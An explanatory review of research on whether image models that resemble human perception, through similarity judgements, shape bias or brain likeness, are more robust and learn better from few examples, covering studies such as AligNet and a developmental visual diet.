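Models that resemble human perception are often more robust and generalise better, but the relationship is mostly weak and depends on the kind of resemblance and robustness. Models whose similarity judgements match people's tend to learn new categories from fewer examples and to cope better with drawings and unusual photographs. Average likeness to human vision poorly predicts whether a model can resist deliberate attacks. Models that rely more on shape do tend to resist attacks better, largely because adversarial training increases both traits.

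A robust model stays accurate when its input changes. Researchers test this by corrupting ordinary photographs with noise, blur or similar damage, and by showing models familiar objects in unfamiliar forms, such as sketches and paintings. They also use natural adversarial examples, which are unaltered photographs that most classifiers get wrong, and adversarial attacks, which produce the adversarial images discussed earlier. Most studies compare existing models, so any correlation between robustness and resemblance to human perception may come from another property of the models, such as their size or training data.

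### Why middling alignment could be the worst

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, argue that a model should learn quickly from people if its internal similarities either closely match theirs or are nearly the reverse. Models in between should learn most slowly.

Their argument treats teaching as sending messages over a noisy line. A teacher sees a new animal, such as a zebra, and can describe it to a student only by answering questions like "Is it more similar to the horse or to the car?" If the student arranges familiar objects exactly as the teacher does, every answer helps to place the zebra. If the two disagree about some comparisons, some of the answers mislead the student, as if the line had flipped them. When they agree on a share a of the comparisons, each answer carries this much information, in bits:

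information per answer = 1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

The number of answers the student needs is proportional to 1 divided by this amount.

| Agreement between teacher and student | Information per answer (bits) | Answers needed, compared with full agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 times as many |
| 70% | 0.12 | 8.4 times as many |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |
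| 30% | 0.12 | 8.4 times as many |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 times as many |

The lower half of the table mirrors the upper half because a student who knows that 90 per cent of the answers are wrong can reverse them all. Labels can be rewritten as comparisons of this kind, so Sucholutsky and Griffiths expect the same pattern when a model learns a category from a few labelled images. A graph of performance against alignment would then be U-shaped.

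They tested this on 491 image models. They measured each model's representational alignment, or how closely its internal similarities match people's, using more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. They then fitted simple classifiers to each model's embeddings, using between 1 and 80 labelled examples of each of the 100 categories in CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs.

The five most aligned models learned best at every number of examples tested, and the least aligned models usually beat those in the middle. A model's distance from average alignment accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in learning from a single example. The relationship was weaker for pictures of clothing and weakest for handwritten digits, which look least like the photographs used to measure alignment.

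These results form a U, but its lowest point may not be where the theory puts it, at 50 per cent agreement with people. The statistical test put the lowest point at the average alignment of the 491 models, because it measured each model's distance from that average in either direction. According to the theory, a model that agrees with people on 55 per cent of comparisons should learn more slowly than one that agrees on 65 per cent, even if 65 per cent is the average. The good results of the least aligned models therefore support the theory only if those models agreed with people less than half the time.

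There is a simpler explanation for at least one group, the BEiT models. These models, which first learn to fill in hidden parts of images, had very low alignment but learned well from few examples. A classifier fitted to a model's embeddings can give extra weight to the most useful features, whereas the alignment score uses the embeddings unchanged. Their embeddings may therefore contain the features that separate the categories without arranging images as people do.

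### Unusual photographs, paintings and sketches

Sucholutsky and Griffiths also compared the models on images unlike those in the standard ImageNet test. The table shows the average accuracy of three groups of five models, ranked by how well their similarities correlated with people's.

| Test images | Most aligned (%) | Average alignment (%) | Least aligned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural adversarial examples | 60 | 10 | 31 |
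| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 62 | 39 | 51 |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48 | 27 | 38 |

The gaps are large, but they come from only 15 of the 491 models and are not adjusted for differences in ordinary accuracy. When the researchers used all the models and controlled for accuracy on ImageNet, the correlations between distance from average alignment and accuracy on these images were only 0.15 to 0.24, so distance accounted for about 2 to 6 per cent of the remaining variation.

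Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that alignment with people is often sufficient, but not necessary, for a model to learn from limited data, be robust and generalise well. The BEiT models are enough to show that alignment is not necessary for learning from few examples. It is harder to show that alignment is sufficient, because the most aligned models may have done well for other reasons. Sucholutsky and Griffiths found that models tended to be both more aligned and better at learning from few examples if they had first trained on a larger version of ImageNet or had learned to imitate another model. Controlling for ImageNet accuracy does not remove all the effects of such differences.

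### Does human likeness protect against attacks?

An adversarial attack searches for the weak points of one model, unlike natural adversarial examples, which are a fixed set of photographs. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) tested whether more human-like models resist such attacks better. For 118 models from the Brain-Score ranking, they compared scores on its 106 benchmarks with accuracy under AutoAttack. AutoAttack combines four attacks, so a model that defeats one through a technical quirk may still fail against another. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4 per cent of its range.

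Average scores were weak predictors of accuracy under attack. Similarity to recordings from primate brains accounted for at most 13 per cent of the variation in accuracy (a correlation of about 0.36). Similarity to human behaviour accounted for 7.1 per cent under the weakest attack and had no statistically significant relationship with accuracy under the stronger ones. The third group of benchmarks, engineering tasks such as recognising distorted and unusual images, accounted for up to 27 per cent.

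Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness to attacks much better. Three of the five that Hoak and colleagues name use cue-conflict images, such as the cat with elephant skin, and give a higher score to models that choose the shape. The positive correlations therefore mean that models that went by shape resisted attacks better. Hoak and colleagues confusingly describe the benchmarks in their conclusion as assessing a preference for texture over shape, which suggests that a preference for texture makes models more robust.

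The other two benchmarks measure how well a model predicts how neurons in V1 and V2, the first two visual areas of the cortex, respond to images of textures. A model can predict these responses well and still name objects by their shape. None of the five benchmarks provides evidence that preferring texture makes a model more robust.

Brain-Score counts the three shape benchmarks as engineering tasks, so its behavioural average excludes them. These benchmarks measure one of the resemblances to people that best predicted robustness, and excluding them makes human-like behaviour look less relevant to robustness than it was.

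The choice of models is a bigger problem. The 118 models include several adversarially trained networks, which were trained to resist attacks. This training also raises shape bias, so these few networks could produce much of the correlation even if shape bias made no difference in the other models. Hoak and colleagues do not report the correlations without them.

Hoak and colleagues also had to leave out seven networks whose first stage imitates V1, because AutoAttack could not run on them. Earlier work had found these networks unusually robust. Many attacks calculate how each pixel affects a model's answer, and they can fail if a network's design obscures this, even when the network has the same weaknesses as others. Hoak and colleagues suspect that such failures made the earlier results too favourable.

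### How many images count as a cat?

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked for a different resemblance to people. Instead of comparing answers to a set of test images, they estimated how varied the images are that a network confidently assigns to a category. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network gave "cat", for example, a probability above 90 per cent. They repeated this many times and measured in how many directions the resulting images varied:

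effective dimension = (sum of the variances)² / sum of the squared variances

If images vary equally in two directions and not at all in any other, the effective dimension is 2. If the variance is 10 in one direction and 1 in the other, the effective dimension is (10 + 1)² / (10² + 1²), or about 1.2.

The researchers used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, each made up of 3,072 numbers. Real photographs of one category had an effective dimension of about 10, while the images that a standard network accepted as members of a category had an effective dimension of about 3,060. The accepted images looked like noise to people. Because the network's categories extend through almost the whole space of possible images, a photograph of a dog is likely to lie very close to an image that the network classifies as a cat. In a simplified mathematical model, the squared distance from a random image to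 a category fell from about 500 to about 50 as the category spread into every dimension.

Among 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had categories with fewer dimensions. The most robust network kept 71 per cent accuracy under attack, but its categories still averaged about 250 dimensions. For a few of its lowest-dimensional categories, including dogs and deer, the adjusted noise began to look like the right animal.

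This link between human likeness and resistance to attacks is clearer than the one in Brain-Score, but it has the same weakness. Adversarial training, the usual way to make such networks robust, could have both reduced the dimensions and improved the robustness. Salvatore and colleagues also only approximated the human category, because they used photographs in place of human judgements. People recognise cats in cartoons and line drawings too, so the human category must be broader than a collection of cat photographs.

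CLIP illustrates how a model can resemble human perception on ordinary images and still be vulnerable to attack. It matches human colour names well, but the images it rated as excellent matches for "a photo of a bedroom" varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions and looked like noise. The range was equally wide for a caption of random letters. Comparing a model with human similarity judgements of photographs tests how the model arranges photographs relative to one another. It provides almost no information about the directions in which photographs hardly vary, which an attack can use.

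Reznik and colleagues compared 17 adversarially trained classifiers with people and found no link between resistance to attacks and human-like boundaries. But all 17 came from near the top of a robustness leaderboard, and the narrow range makes a relationship harder to detect. By contrast, Salvatore and colleagues' networks ranged from no robustness to 71 per cent.

### One architecture, 48 ways of training

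Comparing very different models can produce a correlation that does not hold among similar ones. Suppose three small networks have shape biases of 20, 30 and 40 per cent and accuracies on corrupted photographs of 41, 40 and 41 per cent. Three large networks have shape biases of 50, 60 and 70 per cent and accuracies of 61, 60 and 61 per cent. Shape bias and accuracy are uncorrelated within each size, but their correlation across all six networks is 0.88 because the large networks score higher on both.

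Something similar may explain the results of *Beyond Accuracy: What Matters in Designing Well-Behaved Image Classification Models?* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), which compared 326 models with many different architectures. Shape bias correlated at 0.61 with robustness to corruptions, but also at 0.53 with the number of parameters. Models trained on more images were also more robust to corruptions. Shape bias correlated at only 0.17 with robustness to attacks.

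It also correlated at 0.62 with robustness to images from other domains, but this figure partly reflects the choice of images. Three of the five sets were stylised pictures, edge drawings and silhouettes, which remove or replace an object's normal texture, giving an advantage to models that rely on shape.

Gavrikov and Keuper removed the effect of architecture by comparing 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. They ran every test themselves on the same system, because researchers had resized or cropped the images differently for some published scores. The table shows six of the 48 networks. The adversarial attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.2 per cent of its range.

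| Training | Shape bias (%) | Accuracy on ordinary photographs (%) | Corrupted (%) | Sketches (%) | Attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21 | 76 | 41 | 24 | 18 |
| Modern training recipe | 17 | 80 | 50 | 28 | 40 |
| Heavily altered photographs | 52 | 76 | 60 | 33 | 40 |
| Stylised images only | 81 | 60 | 40 | 30 | 12 |
| Moderate adversarial training | 45 | 72 | 39 | 25 | 66 |
| Strong adversarial training | 72 | 55 | 29 | 19 | 53 |

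The network trained only on stylised images had the highest shape bias of the six and the lowest accuracy under attack. The modern recipe lowered shape bias slightly but improved every kind of accuracy in the table. Across all 48 networks, those with a higher shape bias tended to be less accurate on ordinary photographs.

When Gavrikov and Keuper excluded the adversarially trained networks, shape bias did not correlate significantly with accuracy on corrupted or attacked images. It correlated moderately with accuracy on sketches, paintings and stylised images, which they consider intuitive because such images lack the textures of ImageNet photographs. These results are evidence that shape bias helps when texture is missing, but not that it makes a network robust in general.

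Better generalisation also does not require a higher shape bias. Gavrikov and Keuper describe another ResNet-50 that was trained on 100 million additional images. It generally performed better than the standard version but had the same shape bias of 21 per cent.

### What adversarial training does to the correlations

Adversarial training accounts for much of the apparent link between shape bias and resistance to attacks. In Gavrikov and Keuper's networks, shape bias rose from 21 to as much as 72 per cent as the attacks used in training grew larger. The networks with the highest accuracy under attack were all adversarially trained. Studies that mix these networks with ordinary ones will therefore tend to find that shape-biased models resist attacks, whether or not shape bias contributes to the resistance.

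Even within this group, accuracy under attack rose only until shape bias reached about 45 per cent, and then fell. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that a balance of shape and texture may work best against attacks.

Their own figures suggest a simpler explanation. Strong adversarial training makes a network worse at recognising ordinary photographs, and a network that mislabels a photograph will also mislabel the attacked version. Dividing accuracy under attack by ordinary accuracy shows that the standard network keeps 24 per cent of its accuracy, the moderately trained one 92 per cent and the strongly trained one 96 per cent, so the later decline disappears. Hesse and colleagues divide by ordinary accuracy, while Gavrikov and Keuper do not, so the two studies could reach different conclusions even about the same networks.

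Adversarial training usually raises a model's shape-bias score without improving its use of shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* argues that such unreliable scores help explain why researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether shape or texture improves performance.

Adversarial training cannot explain the link with robustness to corruptions, however. In Gavrikov and Keuper's networks, strong adversarial training lowered accuracy on corrupted images from 41 to 29 per cent, and brought no gain even relative to accuracy on uncorrupted images. The correlation of 0.61 among Hesse and colleagues' models more probably comes from differences in architecture, size and training data.

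### Larger models, brain scans and distorted photographs

Size can also make a model more human-like on one measure and less so on another. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, compared image models with brain scans of people looking at thousands of photographs. They used a model's embeddings to predict how each small region of the brain would respond to held-out photographs. In the areas that process more complex visual information, a typical model's predictions reached up to about 60 per cent of the noise ceiling.

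Models that predicted brain responses better also had embeddings more like those of the best classifier and were more accurate on ImageNet. Yu and colleagues call this accuracy "generalization", but the test photographs, though new to the model, resemble the training images. The result therefore does not show that brain-like models cope better with corrupted images, sketches or adversarial attacks.

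The researchers link the three measures through local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which embeddings vary within a small neighbourhood. The local dimension is 2 if doubling the radius around an image takes in four times as many neighbours, and 3 if it takes in eight times as many. Models with a lower local dimension were more accurate and matched the brain better.

This may usefully describe good embeddings, but it does not explain what makes them good. Larger models and models trained on more data had a lower local dimension, were more accurate and predicted brain activity better. In the main analysis, which used only ConvNeXt networks, the logarithm of a model's size correlated at 0.95 with its accuracy, so the effect of brain likeness is hard to separate from that of size. The correlations persisted but were somewhat weaker when Yu and colleagues combined 51 models from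 four architectures.

In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?*, Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025) found the opposite effect of size when they compared models with people's judgements of image quality. People had rated how different distorted versions of 25 photographs looked from the originals, with 24 types of distortion at five strengths. The researchers checked whether the distances between a model's embeddings of each original and its distorted version followed a similar order to people's ratings.

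Vision transformers' judgements of distortion were less like people's when the models were larger, had seen each training image more often, or were trained with stronger alterations to the images or other methods meant to prevent memorisation. Increasing the number of different images from 1.3 million to 13 million made little difference when the total amount of training stayed the same. In general, the more accurate a model was on ImageNet, the less its judgements resembled people's.

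Training a classifier to give a blurred dog the same label as a sharp one encourages it to ignore the blur, whereas people who recognise both dogs can still see that one picture is worse. If training made a model less sensitive to all distortions equally, the order of its distances would not change, but it may suppress some distortions much more than others. A network could then become more robust to corruptions and, for the same reason, less like people in how it ranks them. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues did not measure robustness, so this remains a possibility.

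Yu and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at ordinary photographs, so their brain measure does not test sensitivity to distortion. The two results are therefore compatible, and they fit the weak agreement among measures of human likeness found in Brain-Score.

### Opposite results on the same photographs

Sucholutsky and Griffiths' most aligned models also performed best on natural adversarial examples. But on the same photographs, Gavrikov and Keuper found that only networks with a strong preference for texture, the less human-like cue, improved much. The network trained with the modern recipe in the table had a shape bias of 17 per cent and scored 17 per cent on these photographs, while the network trained only on stylised images had a shape bias of 81 per cent and scored 2 per cent.

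Both findings can be true because they concern different kinds of resemblance to human perception. Similarity judgements measure how a model arranges ordinary photographs, in which shape and texture nearly always agree, while shape bias measures only how it responds when they conflict. A model can place dogs near wolves and far from cars, as people do, and still follow texture when the two cues conflict.

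The two studies also tested very different models. Sucholutsky and Griffiths' five most aligned models averaged 60 per cent on these photographs, while Gavrikov and Keuper's best ResNet-50 scored 17 per cent. Newer architectures or additional training data could have contributed to the higher scores, and none of Gavrikov and Keuper's 48 networks had either. Their study is therefore better evidence about the effect of shape bias on its own, but it covers only one fairly old architecture and does not show whether the same holds for larger models.

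Holding the architecture fixed does not completely isolate shape bias either, because training methods that increase it also change other things the network learns. The contrast between training on stylised images and adversarial training shows this. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* attempts a more direct test by training a model to match human judgements and comparing it with an otherwise identical model.

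## Does training a model to see more as people do improve it?

Training a model to see more as people do often improves it, but not always because of the resemblance. The most thorough test is of AligNet, a Google DeepMind method that retrains image models using human similarity judgements. The retrained models usually learn a new category better from a single example, but most of that gain remains when the researchers leave out the human judgements. In other experiments, models came to rely more on shape without becoming robust in general, or their attention became more human-like but their accuracy stayed the same.

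Unlike comparisons of existing models, these experiments can show whether learning from human judgements causes a model to improve, but they need the right control. A network that learns from human judgements also gets extra training on particular images, and sometimes learns from a stronger model. Researchers therefore need to compare it with a second network that gets the same training without the human judgements.

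### Labels that record disagreement

An early attempt used the disagreements in human labels. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected about 50 labels for each of 10,000 small CIFAR-10 photographs and trained networks to reproduce the proportion of people who chose each label. If 30 of 50 people called a blurry animal a cat and 20 called it a dog, the penalty was smallest when the network gave "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.4. An image that divides people evenly should therefore fall on the network's category boundary, so this training directly affects where the boundary lies.

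Networks trained on the proportion of people who chose each label did better on images from other collections than networks trained on single labels, and they were more robust to adversarial attacks. However, spreading the probability over several labels can keep a network from becoming overconfident even if the proportions don't come from people. The fairest comparison is with networks trained on labels that are equally spread out but contain no information about which images people find ambiguous.

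### How AligNet works

In the AligNet study, *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (*Nature*, November 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues started from 4.7 million human odd-one-out judgements in the THINGS dataset. Training two models directly on these judgements nearly always made them worse at learning ImageNet categories from one example, perhaps because the judgements cover only 1,854 photographs. The researchers therefore used the judgements to build a "teacher" model that could produce many more.

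The teacher was a large version of SigLIP, a model trained on captioned images. The researchers fitted a matrix of weights that adjusted its embeddings until its odd-one-out choices resembled people's. For three images a, b and c, the teacher gives this probability that a and b are the most similar pair:

P(a and b) = e^s_ab / (e^s_ab + e^s_ac + e^s_bc)

Here s_ab is the similarity of a and b, found by multiplying their embeddings number by number and adding the results. If a cat and a dog have a similarity of 3, and each has a similarity of 1 to a car, the teacher picks the car as the odd one out with a probability of 79 per cent. The researchers fitted these probabilities to estimates of how often people would make each choice, so the teacher also learned which choices were close. Its agreement with human choices rose from 44 to 62 per cent, where the noise ceiling was 67 per cent.

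Next, they used the teacher to simulate judgements about ImageNet. They sorted its 1.28 million training photographs into 500 clusters of images with similar embeddings, then drew ten million sets of three images, two from one cluster and one from another. The teacher assigned a probability to each pair in every set.

Finally, they trained other models, the "students", to match these probabilities. This is called distillation. The students included classifiers trained on ImageNet labels, a smaller SigLIP, CapPa (which learns by writing captions) and DINOv1 and DINOv2 (which learn without labels). The penalty for a mismatch was:

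penalty = sum of p × ln(p / q)

The penalty is 0 when the student's probabilities for the pairs match the teacher's. If the teacher's are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11 (rounded) and the student's are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the penalty is about 0.18. A second penalty kept each student's weights close to their original values, to preserve what it had already learned.

### Where the students became more like people

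Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the student models on Levels, a new dataset of judgements they collected from 473 people. Each question shows three images and asks which is the odd one out. In coarse questions the images come from three different categories, in fine questions they all come from the same category, and in class-boundary questions two come from one category and one from another. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model agreed with the majority of five people, before and after training. Random guessing would score 33 per cent.

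| Model | Coarse | Fine | Class boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifier, medium | 36 → 68 | 46 → 60 | 89 → 94 |
| ImageNet classifier, large | 35 → 69 | 41 → 60 | 94 → 94 |
| CapPa | 43 → 66 | 49 → 60 | 70 → 93 |
| DINOv1 | 52 → 66 | 63 → 63 | 90 → 94 |
| DINOv2 | 57 → 69 | 58 → 62 | 90 → 93 |
| SigLIP | 47 → 68 | 53 → 61 | 82 → 94 |
| Agreement between people | 62 | 66 | 89 |

The ImageNet classifiers already matched people on class-boundary questions, so most of their gains came on the other two kinds. Before the extra training, they did little better than chance on coarse questions. Training on 1,000 labels rewards a network for separating lizards from lemons, but not for placing lizards closer to fish than to lemons. The medium-sized classifier placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds before the extra training, and near other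 animals afterwards.

A model that predicts the majority answer well can score higher than a typical individual, so the students' scores above human agreement don't mean that they are more humanlike than people. The class-boundary questions test whether two members of a category are closer to each other than to an outsider. A network can answer them correctly and still switch from "duck" to "rabbit" too early, so they don't show where it places the boundary on a continuum.

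The student models' uncertainty also became more human-like. On coarse questions, the correlation between the models' uncertainty and how long people took to answer was at most 0.18 before training and roughly 0.4 to 0.5 after. But on a separate test of how people compare small distorted patches of images, scores changed by less than 2 percentage points, and some fell. AligNet therefore mainly changed how the models relate kinds of objects to one another.

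### What the human judgements added

The researchers then tested whether the students had become more useful. They fitted a simple classifier to each model's embeddings using one labelled image per category. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, and DINOv2's accuracy on pet breeds rose 2.7-fold.

To find out why the students improved, the researchers repeated the procedure with a teacher that had never been fitted to human judgements. Its students got most of the same improvement. The human-fitted teacher still had a small but consistent advantage, with better results in 80 of 110 comparisons. Students that learned from randomly drawn sets of three images did substantially worse than those that learned from the clustered sets.

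The same control showed that the human judgements had a large effect on how human-like the students became, but only a small one on how well they learned from a single example. On coarse questions, the medium-sized classifier's resemblance to people rose from 36 to 56 per cent with the ordinary teacher and to 68 with the human-fitted one. DINOv2 fell from 57 to 49 per cent with the ordinary teacher but rose to 69 with the human-fitted one. These results are good evidence that greater human-likeness wasn't the main cause of the one-shot gains.

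The researchers also picked 200 pairs of images on which the two versions of the medium-sized classifier disagreed most about similarity, and asked 49 people to rate how similar each pair was in content. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with the version trained from the human-fitted teacher and at −0.12 with the other, which seemed to rely more on colour and style. Because the pairs were chosen for disagreement, these figures exaggerate the difference on ordinary images.

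The human judgements may have contributed more on BREEDS, four tests of whether a model can recognise new kinds of a familiar category. A classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers, then have to recognise poodles and German shepherds. AligNet improved every model on all four tests. Even the original teacher improved when the researchers trained it on the judgements of its human-fitted version. A stronger teacher can't explain that gain, because both started as the same model. Extra training on well-chosen images could explain it, and the researchers did not report a BREEDS comparison with the ordinary teacher.

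The tasks in BREEDS also suit AligNet's training, which teaches a model how broad categories fit together. A network trained from scratch on only AligNet's simulated judgements did about as well as the other students on two of the four tests. But its accuracy on ImageNet from one example was about 27 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for a SigLIP student of the same size. Knowledge of broad categories helps a model recognise an unfamiliar dog as a dog, but the model also needs detailed knowledge to separate 1,000 kinds of object.

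Results for robustness were mixed. Every model in the main comparison improved on natural adversarial examples, by up to 9.5 percentage points. The average gain was only 1.8 points on corrupted images and 1.4 on sketches, sculptures and similar renditions, and the SigLIP models got slightly worse on both. A newer model, SigLIP2, gained almost no accuracy or lost some on the out-of-distribution tests. Again, there was no comparison with the ordinary teacher, so the human contribution to these results is unknown. None of the tests used adversarial attacks.

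### Eight broad classes

If models differ from people mainly in how they organise broad categories, training models on simpler labels might be enough to bring them closer to people. Mehta and Bonner (2026) tested this in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models* by training networks on 2 to 64 classes.

The researchers made the classes automatically from the embeddings of an existing network, such as CLIP. They found the direction in which the embeddings of all the ImageNet photographs varied most and split the photographs at the median. Splitting them again along the direction with the next most variation gave four classes, and a third split gave eight. They then trained new networks from scratch to predict these classes, with the same images, architecture and settings as a network trained on the usual 1,000 classes.

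Networks trained on as few as eight coarse classes matched or exceeded the 1,000-class network in similarity to the responses of higher visual areas in people and macaques. They also came closer to the human similarity judgements in THINGS than the 1,000-class network and every other model tested, including CLIP and the more recent DINOv3.

The results depended on what the classes were. When Mehta and Bonner divided the images by raw pixel values, the resulting networks resembled the brain less than an untrained network did. Classes based on CLIP may also pass on some human knowledge, since CLIP learned from captions people wrote. But the researchers saw similar trends with classes taken from a network that had learned without labels, and with classes they defined by hand.

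A network trained on eight classes has little reason to learn the difference between a beagle and a poodle, yet it matches human similarity judgements better than networks that can tell them apart. This may be evidence against a close link between resembling people and being useful. The study's abstract does not claim any gain in robustness. Comparing the eight-class and 1,000-class networks on corrupted photographs would be a clean test of robustness, because the networks differ only in their labels.

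### Which human judgements, and for which task?

AligNet's judgements are mostly about what objects are, but other researchers have used judgements about how whole images look. DreamSim, a 2023 method, retrains models on people's choices about which of two images is more like a third. Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, tested models retrained this way on a range of tasks. According to Rajabi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain*, the retrained models were better than the originals at counting objects, finding other pictures of the same object and dividing images into regions. These tasks depend on layout and number, which a classifier can often ignore.

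Rajabi and colleagues used electrical recordings of brain activity (EEG) and the DreamSim models to identify which of 200 images a person was looking at. Each image appeared for 100 milliseconds. With one EEG network, replacing CLIP with its DreamSim version raised accuracy from 29 to 43 per cent, and doing the same with DINOv2 raised it from 21 to 42. Models aligned by two other methods did about as well as the originals. The researchers suggest that DreamSim's judgements capture features such as shape and colour that people register at a glance, while the other methods emphasise similarities that take longer to notice.

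Human judgements unsurprisingly helped here, because the task is itself about human perception, but the advantage was much smaller when the system had to work on a new person. In that case, CLIP's average rose from 7.9 to 11.4 per cent, while the average for DINO, an earlier model in the same family as DINOv2, hardly changed.

Training a vision model to attend where people look did not change its accuracy. In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, Knights (2026) retrained only the attention weights of a vision transformer, using maps of where people had looked in photographs. A control model learned from the same maps paired with the wrong photographs. The attention of the model trained on the correct maps matched people's better than the control's did on all five measures. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs, corrupted photographs and objects in unusual settings was the same as before. The results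 were at least 89 times more likely if accuracy had not changed than if it had.

The change in attention was modest, however. People look more at living things than at other objects, and Knights' measure of this preference was 0.077 for people, 0.021 for the original model and 0.029 for the retrained one. The model had moved only about a seventh of the way towards people, so the experiment can't rule out that a larger change would help or harm. When Knights applied a similar procedure to a ResNet-50, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.3 to 68.7 per cent. Its attention also became less like people's, so the loss can't be attributed to the model seeing more as people do.

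### Training with an infant's eyesight

Lu and colleagues left the labels alone and changed the images. Newborns see blurred, faint and almost colourless images, and their sight improves over years. The researchers combined decades of measurements into what they call a developmental visual diet, or DVD, which takes a network from birth to the age of 25 as it trains. It alters three things:

- **Sharpness.** A person with 20/600 eyesight sees at 20 feet what a person with normal sight sees at 600. To imitate this in an image 224 pixels wide, the researchers' formula gives a blur with a standard deviation of about 9 pixels. For normal sight, the figure is 0.3.
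- **Colour.** Each image is a mixture of its grey and full-colour versions. The share of colour rises from 0 at birth to 100 per cent in adulthood.
- **Contrast.** A program breaks the image into wave patterns of different widths, deletes the weak ones and puts the rest back together. As the simulated child gets older, fewer patterns fall below the threshold.

The contrast threshold at an age of t months is:

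threshold = strongest pattern × β × (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

C is the contrast sensitivity at that age, on a scale from 0 to 1, and β and λ are settings that the researchers chose. If β is 0.0001, λ is 100 and C is 0.5 at 50 months, the program deletes every pattern weaker than 1/20,000 of the strongest.

The main variants differ in how quickly the simulated child ages. Each pass through the training images adds four months in DVD-P, two in DVD-B and one in DVD-S, so DVD-S simulates poor sight for longest. The table compares two of these variants with a standard ResNet-50, all three trained on 1.5 million images.

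| Training | Shape bias (%) | Accuracy on ordinary images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 34 | 63.0 |
| DVD-P | 70 | 65.0 |
| DVD-B | 83 | 58.7 |

The DVD-S variant reached a shape bias of 90 per cent. DVD-P shows that a network can double its shape bias without losing accuracy, although increasing it further reduced accuracy.

The networks also did better at finding shapes hidden in natural scenes. DVD-S found 36 per cent of them, compared with 9 per cent for a standard ResNet-50. A network trained on stylised images, which also has a high shape bias, found only 14 per cent. The network therefore seems to have learned from the infant diet to use overall shape, not just to avoid texture when the two conflict.

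### Why the infant diet makes networks more robust

Lu and colleagues tested DVD-B on 16 kinds of image corruption, including noise, blur, rain and heavy compression. When the corruption was severe, DVD-B was about twice as accurate as the standard network under noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate when image quality was poor. As objects and faces became blurrier, its accuracy fell about as gradually as people's did.

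We would expect some of these gains from practice alone, because a network trained on blurred images should cope better with blur whether or not it has become more human-like. Practice is a weaker explanation for the gains under noise and rain, which the diet does not imitate. Both networks were also trained on images with the same ordinary alterations, including some blurring, so the difference between them must come from the diet.

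Two controls tested which parts of the diet mattered. When the researchers applied the same degradations in random order, shape bias was markedly lower than with the natural order, so the effect depends partly on order. They also trained networks with only some of the three changes. Contrast alone gave a shape bias of 73 per cent and sharpness alone gave 41, compared with 85 for all three together in this experiment. Contrast also contributed most to robustness, although the three changes together gave the strongest and broadest gains.

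Lu and colleagues say that weak patterns in an image tend to carry texture and strong ones the outlines of objects. Deleting the weak patterns early in training would therefore force a network to start with shape. If that is why the method works, removing fine texture at the right time may matter more than imitating infants. Lu and colleagues describe the contrast step as an approximation of infant sight. Removing weak patterns at a rate unlike any child's visual development would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

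The diet also made networks more resistant to adversarial attacks, but only to attacks that changed the image very slightly. Under the strongest version of one standard attack, which could change each pixel value by at most 0.1 per cent of its range, accuracy was 39 per cent for DVD-B and 11 per cent for the standard network. Adversarially trained networks did well against such attacks but were only about half as accurate as DVD-B under one kind of random noise. Their training also took 4.6 times as much computing time.

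In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to networks that learn from unlabelled videos. They trained the networks on images that went from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp, and kept the frames in their natural order. They also concluded that the infant progression helps explain how robust vision can develop.

### More shape bias without general robustness

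Other ways of raising shape bias have not reliably made networks more robust. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, trained networks on different combinations of ordinary photographs, drawings of their edges and stylised images. Training on stylised images was essential for high robustness to corruptions, but robustness did not clearly correlate with shape bias. The researchers concluded that the variety of styles had made the networks robust and that the higher shape bias was a by-product.

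Shape bias can also rise without any attempt to imitate people. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained an ordinary image network partly with a teacher model that had learned from event-camera recordings. An event camera records only changes in brightness, and its recordings show edges more reliably than texture. The image network came close to people on the cue-conflict test, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 73.9 to 69.7 per cent.

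The student was more robust than the standard network to fine-grained noise and to attacks that changed pixel values by up to 0.4 per cent of their range. It also scored higher on grey photographs, with 64.6 per cent compared with the standard network's 62.4 per cent. Kihara and colleagues trained other students with teachers that had learned from grey or black-and-white images. These students resisted attacks less well, so losing colour does not explain the whole effect.

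Heavy pixelation had the opposite effect. It breaks up the edges that the student relied on, and the student kept a smaller share of its accuracy than the standard network did. Under heavy JPEG compression, which removes fine texture but leaves most edges in place, the student kept a larger share.

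## Do models and people agree on hard and borderline cases?

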